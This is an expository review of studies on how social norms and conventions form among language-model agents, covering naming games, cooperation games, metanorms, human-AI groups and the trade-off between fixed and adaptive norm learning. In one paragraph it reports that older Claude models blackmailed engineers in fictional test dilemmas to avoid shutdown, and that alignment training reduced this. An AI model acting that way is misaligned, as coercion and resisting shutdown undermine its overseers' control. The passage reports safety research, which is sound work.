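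Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at the same pool, but this pattern fails the test of social maintenance because they would drink there however the others reacted. High-frequency trading firms race to react to price changes before their rivals do. A dedicated cable cut the round-trip time for signals between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. The race is socially maintained, since no firm would pay for this speed without competitors, but it fails the test of multiple equilibria because every such market moves toward the highest speed available.

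Sharecropping in India looks more like a norm. In a survey of over 300 villages, almost everyone in a village split the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms differed even between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

The multiple-equilibria test is the most debatable. If every group came to punish theft, the ban on theft would fail the test, even though the members of each group expected one another to follow it and enforced it. Passing suggests that a group's own history shaped its behaviour, but agents may still be enforcing a norm that fails.

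### How 24 agents agree on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models can agree on a name without a leader. At each step, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five rounds and was instructed to maximise its own points. The prompt did not mention that the agent belonged to a group.

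If everyone picks at random, two agents match one time in ten, so each loses 35 points per round on average. Once everyone uses the same letter, each gains 100 points per round. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Llama models, all from 2023 or 2024. All four reached a shared letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from 26 letters. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) found that groups always reached agreement with each of three open-weight models.

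In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after matching its first partner and switched 97.3% of the time after failing to match. A letter that happened to become more common therefore produced more matches and spread further.

Different runs settled on different letters, but some letters won much more often than others, even when agents had no preference at the start. This happened because of how agents reacted to their past interactions. An agent that played Q against M and then M against Q returned to Q only 45% of the time, whereas one that played M against Q and then Q against M returned to M 85% of the time. Differences like this made M more common in the group, although an agent tested on its own would have seemed unbiased.

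The shared letter is a norm by Anagnou and Salge's tests, though it passes the multiple-equilibria test only weakly. It is a convention in the terms used here, because both agents lose points when they fail to match.

Some of these conventions were fragile. Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other one. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and which letter the group was using. Ashery and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with people in which the threshold was about 25%.

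Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have recognised the naming game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the original team, responds that the collective biases and tipping points arose from the group's own dynamics and differed between models. The objection is strong against the claim that agents discovered how to coordinate, but it does less to explain which letter they chose, because an agent can know that groups usually agree without knowing whether to play Q or M.

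### Why a large group always picks the same word

The number of agents can determine whether a convention passes the third test. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the naming game with eleven pairs of words and four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. With two words and a memory of five rounds, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory, so they could simulate thousands of agents from these probabilities without running the model each time.

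Small groups could settle on either word, but as groups grew, they settled on the same one more often, and eventually every time. For example, GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but the share of runs that settled on "African" rose with group size from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100%. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Individual Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

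Luck can outweigh a slight bias in a small group but almost never in a large one. As a simplified example, suppose each agent's early choices lean towards one word by 52% to 48%. That word takes the early lead about 58% of the time in a group of 24, if ties count as half, and more than 99.99% of the time in a group of 10,000.

The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Above that size, repeated runs no longer produce different conventions, so Anagnou and Salge conclude that the shared word is not a norm. That seems a little harsh, because Flint and colleagues found that in some cases the losing word would also have been stable if every agent had started out using it. The agents still have the same reason to match each other, even though repeated runs no longer lead them to the other word.

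However, large groups of Llama agents never settled on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", so they failed even the test of regularity.

The main lesson for developers is that testing one agent, or twenty, may not predict what thousands will do. But agreeing on a word is easier than cooperating when that means giving something up.

### Giving to strangers over ten generations

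In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play twelve rounds of a version of the donation game, starting with 10 units each. In each round, a donor chose how much to give up, and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could not expect the recipient to repay it. The donor saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as a donor, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

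Before playing, each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy. After the game, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The researchers repeated this for ten generations and ran the whole experiment five times with each of three models, all released in 2024.

The best runs ended with thousands of units per agent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hundreds for Gemini 1.5 Flash and tens for GPT-4o. Cooperation declined in all five GPT-4o runs, and several Gemini runs improved before collapsing. One late Claude strategy started by giving 62%, then based its donations mostly on what the recipient had last given, and reduced them for anyone who had given less than 24%. A late GPT-4o strategy started by giving 6% and never gave more than 42%.

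Cooperation among Claude agents grew in three of five runs and failed in two. Agents in the first generation gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in the runs where it grew, and 44% and 47% in the runs where it failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group is bound to fail if its initial generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to establish this, but they do show that copies of one model can end up with different levels of cooperation.

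Another experiment partly tested social maintenance. When donors could see only one round back instead of three, cooperation increased less among Claude agents and no longer increased among Gemini agents. Donors with less information are less able to reward generosity and refuse free-riders, so the result suggests that these responses helped sustain cooperation. A complete test would have hidden all of the recipient's past behaviour.

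In another version, a donor could spend resources to take twice that amount away from the recipient as punishment. Gemini agents punished in 14.3% of encounters and ended up much poorer. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.7% and changed little. Claude agents did better than before but punished only about once in 1,700 encounters. The threat of punishment may have deterred free-riding, but the five runs varied so much that the improvement may also have been partly luck.

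All three models are now several generations old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The more lasting finding is that whether a model cooperates in one round is a poor predictor of how a group of its copies will behave over many rounds.

### Managing a lake without a payoff table

In Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, agents fished from a shared lake without being told how their actions affected their long-term payoffs. The stock of fish regrew according to this formula:

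growth = r × S × (1 − S/K)

Here S is the stock left after fishing, K is the most the lake can hold, and r is the growth rate. If a lake that can hold 100 fish has 50 left, it regains 5 fish when r is 0.2 and 15 when r is 0.6. If greedy fishing leaves only 20, it regains 3.2 at the lower rate and 9.6 at the higher one. Agents also had to eat, so a group could fail by fishing too little as well as too much.

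In each round, agents decided how hard to fish and whether to pay to punish someone. They saw how well some of the others had done, proposed a rule in plain language, and voted on which proposal the group should adopt. The researchers gave each agent an altruistic or selfish attitude at the start and stopped each run after 50 rounds. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, with ten runs per condition.

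When fish grew back quickly, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often lasted all 50 rounds, significantly longer than groups with any other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups typically lasted about 30 rounds. When fish grew back slowly, the larger models survived longer if they started out altruistic, while the smaller ones collapsed early whatever their initial attitude. Most differences between models at this slower rate could have been due to chance.

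The researchers removed the vote, the information about others' success, or both to see what helped groups last. Groups with neither lasted about 16 rounds, against a comparison average of about 21. Groups with only the information did little better, perhaps because agents copied whoever had just caught the most fish. Voting alone worked well for some groups, and those that started out selfish lasted 38 rounds on average. But GPT-4o groups with only a vote lasted about 17, compared with 32 for the other models tested.

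These groups stated their norms openly, so the agents did not have to infer an unwritten rule from behaviour. The experiment shows that an agreed rule can help a group of agents restrain itself, and that some models use such a rule better than others.

Gupta and colleagues came closest to testing social maintenance in a preliminary simulation with simple rule-following agents. When they switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation declined quickly. They did not report the same test with language models.

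### Reasoning models in a public goods game

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a choice that people had faced in an earlier experiment. Seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away.

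The researchers compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. All the models were from 2024 or early 2025. The table shows some of the results. If no agent used sanctions, each would earn 40 tokens per round when everyone contributed nothing and 52 when everyone contributed everything.

| | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Earnings per round |
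|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 |

People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. All the reasoning models contributed less than the ordinary ones, and o1-mini agents contributed a quarter of their tokens or less in 69% of cases. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can lead models to make individually rational choices that harm the group.

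The paper's own figures complicate this, because o3-mini contributed more the more it reasoned, although results at the high setting varied widely. The ordinary and reasoning models also differed in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The reasoning models of late 2026 may not behave like o1-mini.

Contributions are also an incomplete measure of success. At the high setting, o3-mini's contributions should have left each agent with about 47.5 tokens per round before sanctions. The agents ended with 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed or punished, because sanctions destroyed about 10 tokens per agent per round. Alsobay and colleagues found similar but less extreme losses among people. The ordinary models relied mostly on rewards, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded.

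### Punishing the punishers

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that groups might overcome second-order free-riding with a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) describes indirect reciprocity as an alternative that doesn't require agents to give up short-term gains to punish.

In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) looked for metanorms in groups of seven agents running on a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. Each agent either took a test honestly, for an average of 50 points, or cheated for about 30 more. Everyone then learned who had cheated and discussed the results. During the discussion, an agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. With these numbers, cheating lowers an agent's expected score once the chance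 of being punished by one agent is above a third. If failing to punish a cheater also brought a 90-point penalty, punishing would raise an agent's expected score whenever the chance of that penalty was above 22%.

The researchers assigned each agent levels of boldness and vengefulness. Punishment was most common when both were high, but it often failed to support honesty. In two of the ten runs where both were high, almost every agent cheated, and agents who punished cheating were punished themselves because the others judged that they were disrupting order. In two more runs, an honest agent attacked a cheater and another cheater retaliated.

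The paper's abstract reports that agents developed a norm of punishing those who do not punish cheating. In the runs the paper describes, agents developed nearly the opposite norm, which protected cheaters from punishment. This is still a norm about punishing, but it formed among agents that had been told to be bold and vengeful.

Horiguchi and colleagues then let higher-scoring agents pass on their personalities, written as short descriptions, over 40 generations. Cheating remained common in one of five trials but quickly disappeared in two others. The trials started with different random personalities, so the results are consistent with multiple equilibria but don't quite test for them.

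### Whose goals are these?

In most of these experiments, the researchers set the agents' goals. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to maximise their units, and Ashery and colleagues told theirs to maximise their points. In earlier experiments by Köster and colleagues, reinforcement learners earned points for enforcing taboos that the researchers had chosen.

Anagnou and Salge object that the outcomes of these experiments follow largely from the payoffs. The experiments show that language models can sustain norms when someone gives them a stake, but not which norms they would form on their own. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent whose employer tells it to "get a good deal". The agent may also try to be helpful to the supplier's agent, and it has no score that determines how to weigh the two. There is therefore no payoff table from which to predict the norms that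 would form among many such agents.

Anagnou and Salge accept that laboratory experiments with people specify payoffs too. But they point out that researchers know a great deal about what people care about outside the laboratory, and very little about what language models act as though they care about.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o received the same rules and goal in the donor game, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet often built up cooperation and GPT-4o never did. The payoffs alone can't explain this, so some difference between the models must have contributed. The experiment doesn't show what that difference was, or whether it would matter in a setting without points.

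Some studies have withheld some of the instructions or information that experimenters usually give agents. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not tell their agents to maximise earnings, but their prompt said that the agents were in a public goods game, which the models had probably read about. Gupta and colleagues hid the formula that linked fishing to future catches, but gave agents an initial attitude and let them starve. In a simulation that Anagnou and Salge discuss, GPT-4o agents simply learned that a bar was nearby. They began to use shared hashtags, and some left the crowded bar for the benefit of the others. But the prompt called it the El Farol Bar, which is also the name of a well-known puzzle about crowding. The agents behaved the same way when the researchers shortened the name to "Bar", but the models could still have recognised the puzzle.

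These replies narrow the objection but do not answer it. Anagnou and Salge suggest comparing groups given an explicit payoff with otherwise identical groups given only a vague instruction. Researchers could also compare models before and after fine-tuning to see where a tendency came from. They would need to measure what agents do after a sanction, since a language model may apologise and promise to change without changing its behaviour.

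### One AI player among three people

Norms may form differently when some members of a group are human. *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) studied the people in such groups, using a ten-round public goods game with 236 participants. Each group had three people and one computer-controlled player, which the researchers described as either a human or an AI. This player always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average contribution from the previous round.

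Each player had 100 tokens per round, and the multiplier was 1.5. Average contributions began at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, whichever label the fourth player had. The estimated difference in contributions between the labels was about one token and could easily have been due to chance. In both kinds of group, people gave more after the others had given more. The median participant thought that the others gave about 41 tokens, which was accurate, and that the others expected about 46. These beliefs are close to Bicchieri's empirical and normative expectations, and the AI label barely changed them.

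After the game, participants chose once whether to cooperate with another member of their group, and the label again made no significant difference. Answers differed significantly on only one survey question about the group. People with an AI-labelled member agreed slightly less that they had adjusted their behaviour to what the others expected.

Mutzner and colleagues call this pattern normative equivalence. They estimate that any effect of the label is unlikely to exceed about four tokens. This estimate is probably too precise, because their analysis accounted for differences between individuals but not between groups. There were only about 79 groups, and the three people in each responded to the same totals.

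More surprisingly, it hardly mattered whether the computer player gave everything or nothing. Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who was free-riding, and nobody could punish anyone. Teammates might react very differently to an AI agent that visibly took advantage of them. The human majority may also have helped sustain cooperation. Mutzner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines, and only rewards and punishments together closed the gap.

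The study shows that people can keep following a cooperative norm when a player in their group is labelled as an AI. It could not show a norm forming between people and AI, because the computer player followed a fixed rule and could not learn what the others expected of it.

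## Learning a norm once or continuing to adapt

The computer-controlled player in Mutzner and colleagues' public goods game followed the same rule for all ten rounds. An agent could instead revise its estimate of the group's norms after every interaction. A fixed agent is easier to test and rely on, but its rule no longer fits when the norms change or when it joins another group. An adaptive agent can keep up with such changes, but it may also adjust its behavior when the norms haven't changed.

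### What can still change after training

Suppose an agent learns during training that people in an office wash their own cups, and the office later hires a cleaner. What the agent does next depends on how its developers built it.

| Design | What can change after training | What happens when the office hires a cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed behaviour | Nothing | The agent keeps washing its own cup |
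| In-context learning | Behaviour, while the evidence is in the model's input | The agent sees others leave their cups and does the same, but may start again next week |
| Changing parameters or lasting memory | Behaviour, and what the agent carries from one week to the next | The agent stores the new norm and follows it next month |

When Köster and colleagues tested each forager alone in a room, it could no longer learn, so its behaviour was fixed. The language models in NormGym and LoSoNA learned in context. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reserves the term "continual learning" for language-model agents that use experience to update their parameters, their lasting memory, or both.

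In-context learning combines learning once with continuing to adapt. During training, the model learns how to find out what a group expects, and its parameters don't change afterwards. For example, it may learn that a sudden silence often means disapproval, which is useful in an office it has never seen. It then updates its estimate of the group's norm with each new piece of evidence. This isn't one-off learning in the sense used here, which means acquiring the norms themselves in a single period and then applying them unchanged.

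Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about where an agent should store what it learns. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) explains that developers often avoid changing the model's parameters because retraining a large model after every session is too expensive, and fine-tuning it on a few recent interactions can damage its general abilities. Developers can more easily update the harness, which is everything around the model, including its instructions, saved memories and control code. Updating the harness costs little and takes effect immediately.

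### How to score an agent that starts out ignorant

*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, a paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues for agents that keep adapting. It objects that most current methods treat a society's values as something developers can collect once and build into a model. The paper also sets out a formal standard for judging how well an agent copes with norms it doesn't know.

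In this account, the agent faces an unknown environment θ = (C, σ, π*), which has three parts:

- C is the group's classification scheme. C(s, a) is 1 if the group forbids action a in situation s, and 0 if it permits it.
- σ is the sanctioning scheme, which gives the probability of each response to a violation.
- π* is the way members behave, given C and σ. It is an equilibrium, so no member would gain by departing from it alone.

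The agent gives each possible environment a probability, b(θ), and updates it after each action according to the feedback:

new b(θ) ∝ P(feedback | θ, action) × old b(θ)

An agent's reward in a given environment is the material payoff minus the sanctions it can expect there. A good plan also accounts for what the agent will learn. Asking a colleague about the cups takes a minute but may prevent weeks of irritation. This type of problem is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process.

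The agent's competence depends on how it compares with an agent that knows the environment from the start. If V(θ) stands for an agent's total expected reward in environment θ, the agent is ε-competent when

average over θ of [V(θ) of the informed agent − V(θ) of this agent] ≤ ε

The average gives more weight to environments the agent is more likely to meet. Suppose an agent works in ten equally likely offices. If it loses nothing in nine of them and 50 points in the tenth, its average loss is 5 points. It could therefore score well on average while serving one unusual group badly.

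An agent could also score well by breaking rules only when nobody is looking. To detect this, the paper defines sanction regret as the number of forbidden actions an agent takes beyond what members themselves take in equilibrium:

sanction regret = E[Σ γᵗ C(s, a)] for the agent − E[Σ γᵗ C(s, a)] for π*

Here E is the expected value, and the sum runs over every step t. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later violations less weight. If members leave a dirty cup twice a month on average and the agent does so seven times, its sanction regret, ignoring γ, is 5, even if nobody notices. Low sanction regret is the paper's measure of normative compliance.

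Neither score is enough by itself. For example, the reinforcement learners in NormGym that mostly stood still would have had fairly low sanction regret, but they were of little use.

### Rules that an agent can learn only by breaking them

Some losses from ignorance are unavoidable. Suppose a newcomer knows that a group has one of four equally likely norms, and it loses 20 points each time it breaks the real one. It can't watch anyone or ask, and has to act each time. If it tries the norms one after another, it will break the real one zero, one, two or three times before finding it, so it will lose 30 points on average. No agent can achieve an ε below 30 under these conditions, however intelligent it is.

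Prior knowledge lowers this limit. If one norm has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, an agent that tries the most likely one first will on average break the real norm 0.6 times and lose 12 points. Watching others lowers the limit further, possibly to almost zero. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper conjectures that human groups have enough in common for agents to become highly competent, partly because these groups have many rules and identifiable institutions that interpret those rules.

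The paper also proposes new institutions that AI agents could consult. A citizens' assembly or expert panel would maintain a written standard, and an agent with a difficult case could request a judgment through an online service before acting. For example, a trade association might rule on whether its members' purchasing agents may drop a supplier because a politician asked them to. An agent with fixed parameters could then follow changes in the standard by looking them up. This would suit official rules better than everyday manners, because people are unlikely to convene an assembly to settle a point of manners.

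### Allowing for the possibility of change

When the norm changes, the agent has to learn again, and its confidence in the old norm can slow it down. A simple Bayesian learner treats the norm as unknown but constant. Suppose it starts undecided between "wash your own cup" and "leave it for the cleaner", and that people do what the norm requires 90% of the time. Each washed cup multiplies the odds of the first norm by 9, so after 20 washed cups the learner is almost certain. If the office then hires a cleaner and everyone starts leaving their cups, the learner must see 20 cups left just to become undecided again.

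A learner that allows for a 1% chance of change before each observation recovers much faster. After one cup is left behind, it gives the cleaner norm a probability of only about 9%, so one forgetful colleague doesn't mislead it. That probability rises to about 50% after the second cup and about 90% after the third.

Oldenburg and Tan's learner is the type that adapts more slowly, because it assumes that norms don't change. That assumption helped it learn quickly in a stable world, but would probably make it slow to give up a norm that the group had abandoned.

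### When adapting does more harm than good

To calculate when adaptation is worthwhile, suppose an office has one of four possible washing-up norms. Before each interaction, there is a 1% chance that the norm switches to one of the other three at random. A fixed agent and an adaptive agent both start with the right norm.

The fixed agent does well at first, breaking the current norm about 10% of the time on average over 20 interactions. In the long run, the office is equally likely to have any of the four norms, so the agent breaks the current norm 75% of the time.

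The adaptive agent needs three violations to find the new norm after each change. If the norm changes once every 100 interactions, the agent is wrong about 3% of the time.

But people frown for many reasons. Suppose there is a 5% chance in each interaction that the adaptive agent mistakes unrelated irritation for disapproval and abandons the right norm. It then tries all three wrong norms before returning to the right one. In 100 interactions, it reacts to about one real change and five false alarms, so it violates the norm about 18 times (slightly fewer when these episodes overlap).

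| | First 20 interactions | First 100 interactions | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed agent | 10% | 34% | 75% |
| Adaptive agent, no false alarms | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Adaptive agent, 5% false alarms | 18% | 18% | 18% |

If members always keep to their own norm, each percentage is also the agent's sanction regret per 100 interactions, without the weighting for time.

The fixed agent's total violations exceed the adaptive agent's only after about 40 interactions, so an agent that will interact with the group only 20 times would do better to stay fixed than to adapt with so many false alarms. If the norm changed a tenth as often, the fixed agent's total would exceed the adaptive agent's only after roughly 350 interactions.

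The adaptive agent could also wait for two frowns in a row before giving up a norm that has been working. It would then react to a real change one violation later, but the chance of a false alarm would fall from 5% to 0.25%. Its violation rate would drop from about 18% to about 5%, which is better than the fixed agent even over 20 interactions. This works only if the two frowns have unrelated causes, and one colleague in a bad mood all afternoon could easily produce both.

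### How fast everyday norms change

Widely shared norms seem to change slowly. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings from 2000–2003 with new ones from 2023–2024. People in 22 societies had rated how appropriate 12 behaviours were in ten situations, such as eating on a bus or arguing in a library. The table shows some of the changes, on a scale from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate).

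| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95.5% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86.4% |
| Talking | −0.02 | 45.5% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 13.6% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18.2% |

Even the largest change averaged less than 0.03 points a year. An agent that had learned these norms once, in 2003, would still have been roughly right 20 years later. The changes also tended to go in the same direction in different societies, so an agent could perhaps have anticipated some of them. But the researchers had only two points in time and mostly convenience samples, so they can't say whether the changes were steady or sudden.

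The direction of change may be related to how behaviour affects other people. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023) reports that, over 50 years, Americans became less accepting of behaviours that tend to bother bystanders because they are loud, aggressive or take up space. Eriksson and colleagues had predicted this from a theory that hearing that a behaviour is harmful or unfair is more likely to change people's minds than hearing that it goes against tradition.

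These surveys can't show how fast norms change in a particular office or group of friends. A small group can change its norms in an afternoon, for example after an argument or when a new manager arrives. Winiarek and colleagues note that the norms of small groups evolve, but their LoSoNA benchmark tests only one reply under one norm.

An agent can also face frequent change even when no group changes its norms. A delivery agent that visits 30 offices a day may encounter a different norm at each one. It needs to recognise that the previous office's norm no longer applies, but it doesn't need to forget that norm.

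### A simulated society with a new norm every decade

In an early experiment with language-model agents, *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) simulated a society from 2000 to 2050 in which the norm changed every decade. In one decade, agents were supposed to ensure that everyone shared the benefits of technology, and in the next, to put environmental sustainability first. Every two simulated years, another language model scored each agent on its behaviour and its answers to a questionnaire about the current norm.

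The researchers compared a new method, EvolutionaryAgent, with two existing types of agent, ReAct and Reflexion. Both existing types used feedback from the last three assessments to improve their answers, and Reflexion also wrote reflections on what had gone wrong. Both improved within a decade, but their scores fell when the norm changed. ReAct scored lower in 2010, 2020 and 2030 than it had two years before each of those dates. Reflexion adapted better than ReAct within a decade, but its scores also dropped sharply afterwards because its memories of the old norm still influenced its answers.

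EvolutionaryAgent adapted a population instead of a single agent. The highest-scoring agents survived and produced offspring that mixed their personalities, careers and worldviews, with some random changes. The offspring replaced the lowest-scoring agents. The population's scores stayed fairly steady when the norm changed, probably because its members were varied enough that some already suited the new norm.

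This solution works by discarding agents that don't fit, so a company with one customer-service agent could not easily use it. The norms were also broad slogans that the researchers had mostly written in advance, and much of the test was stating the right opinions. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones might do much better. The more lasting result is that Reflexion's memory, which had helped it under one norm, hurt its performance when the norm changed.

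The more recent benchmarks don't test whether agents keep adapting, because the norm stays the same throughout each NormGym run and each chat in Jacniacki and Bilski's SCENE. A simple extension would be to change NormGym's hidden rule after 100 of the 200 steps and count how many violations it takes for the model to notice the change. The existing results aren't encouraging, since models' guesses in Li and colleagues' experiment hardly improved after the first 50 steps.

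### Rewriting the instructions or retraining the model

Other research from 2026 compares the places where an agent could store what it learns. It studies how language models keep up with changes in facts and tasks, not in norms.

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), in-context learning brought the largest gain of any single method across four benchmarks. Adding reinforcement learning, which changed the model's parameters, further improved the average result for every in-context method tested. The two kinds of learning can therefore complement each other, at least on tasks where a program can check the answers.

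*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods under different kinds of change, all using the small model Qwen3-8B. Three types of method are especially relevant here. Prompt rewriting revises the model's written instructions or a saved list of advice without changing its parameters. Self-distillation changes the parameters but trains the model to stay close to its earlier answers, so that it forgets less. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters according to a reward.

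When the model had to learn three unrelated subjects in turn, prompt rewriting was fast but unstable. With one such method, GEPA, accuracy on financial questions rose by almost 40% during training on them, then fell almost to its starting level after training on biology. Only SDFT, a self-distillation method, finished with accuracy on all three subjects at or above where it started.

A second test used facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The model had to learn the new facts without losing others that were still true. An agent would face a similar task in an office that hires a cleaner but keeps all its other norms. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 (out of 1). SDFT, which had been very stable in the first test, fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, made smaller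 gains on new facts than GEPA but avoided the trade-off between new and old facts that affected the other methods that changed parameters.

In a third test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The evidence in any one report is weak, and some patterns last only a few years. GRPO did badly because it sometimes reinforced answers that were right by luck. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, compared with around 50% for guessing.

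The results fit the calculation about false alarms. A method that responds quickly is useful when a change is clear but harmful when the evidence is noisy. A group's reactions can be clear, as when a manager announces a new rule, or noisy, as when three people seem slightly colder than last week. An agent may therefore need different methods for different kinds of evidence. The researchers caution against treating their results as a ranking, since larger models might behave differently. None of the tests included other agents that responded to the model's actions.

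The right amount of forgetting also depends on whether an old norm is likely to return. Researchers in continual learning have long tried to prevent neural networks from overwriting earlier knowledge. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) argues that prioritizing retention can slow adaptation when the environment changes. An agent that works in one office on Mondays and another on Tuesdays should remember both sets of norms. But if an agent works in only one office and that office permanently drops a norm, remembering the norm has little value and may cause the same trouble that Reflexion had.

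### Whether a single round of training carries over

Learning a norm once would be more attractive if agents could apply what they learned to situations unlike those in training. Evidence on whether they can is mixed for alignment training, which developers use to make models behave well.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied older Claude models from Anthropic that had sometimes behaved badly when tested on fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training a model on similar dilemmas improved its test score but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is a rather different task. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants it to behave and why,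 also helped.

This suggests that a model may generalise better from learning the reasons for a rule than from practising the rule. An agent that understands why fishers share their catch might respond better when a neighbour is sick than one that has only learned to give half. But reasons are less helpful for arbitrary norms, and the study tested ethical conduct, not adaptation to a local group.

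### The case for an agent that stays the same

An important advantage of a fixed agent is that its test results still apply after release, provided that it meets similar situations. If it completes 3,000 independent trials without breaking a rule, a developer can be 95% confident that it breaks the rule less than once in 1,000 trials. If the agent's memory or parameters keep changing, that estimate applies only to the version that was tested.

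In-context learning offers only part of this advantage, because the agent's parameters are the same as in the tests but its behaviour depends on the input. If 20 yes-or-no features of a conversation could affect what the agent does, there are more than a million combinations to test. An agent that adopts whatever norm it finds may also adopt a harmful one. The EvolutionaryAgent paper warns that agents which keep evolving may behave unpredictably. It recommends extensive testing in simulated societies and says regulators would need to monitor the direction in which norms are changing.

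Other members benefit from predictability too. Under the Knight First Amendment Institute paper's theory of enforcement, people need stable classifications to know which behaviour to avoid and which to punish. The paper still argues for adaptation, because groups face new events and change their minds about how to live together. It notes that legislatures and courts can change a rule without unsettling everything else, as when governments began to require seatbelts. Unwritten norms have no such procedure, so an agent may find it hard to tell whether a few violations are the start of a new norm.

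If every member of a group adapts to what the others do, a norm can disappear even though nobody wanted to abandon it. In the earlier example of a repeated public goods game, one player gave nothing and three matched the average of the others. The three matchers' contributions fell from 10 tokens each to about 3 by the fourth round and would have kept falling towards zero. Suppose an agent that always gives 10 replaces one of the matchers. The remaining two then each give about 6.7 tokens in the second round and 5.6 in the third, and settle at 5.

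This commitment leaves the agent worse off. Once contributions have settled, the pot returns 8 tokens to each player. The agent starts each round with 20 tokens and ends with 18, 2 fewer than if everyone had withheld, while the free-rider ends with 28. A self-interested agent would not make this commitment, but a developer who cared about the whole group might, because the four players together earn 12 tokens more per round than if nobody contributed.

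Obligations disappeared in a similar way in Oldenburg and Tan's simulation of successive generations. Even agents that had once followed an obligation could give it up when they saw too few others following it.

### Following learned rules until they stop working

Oldenburg and Tan suggest that agents should follow learned rules by default in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and agree on new norms with others when that is feasible and worth the effort. They base this on recent accounts of how people use norms. People can ask what a norm is for and whether it makes sense in the case at hand, but doing so every time would take too much thought.

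In the office, such an agent would wash its own cup every day without reconsidering. If a burst pipe cut off the water, the agent would work out that the norm exists to spare others the mess, and might take the cup home. If the office hired a cleaner, the agent might ask whether people still wanted to wash their own cups.

The mixture keeps much of the predictability of a fixed agent, because most days are ordinary. It also reduces false alarms, since the agent doesn't reconsider the norm every time someone shows disapproval. Oldenburg and Tan propose it as future work but haven't tested it; their agents only inferred rules and followed them.

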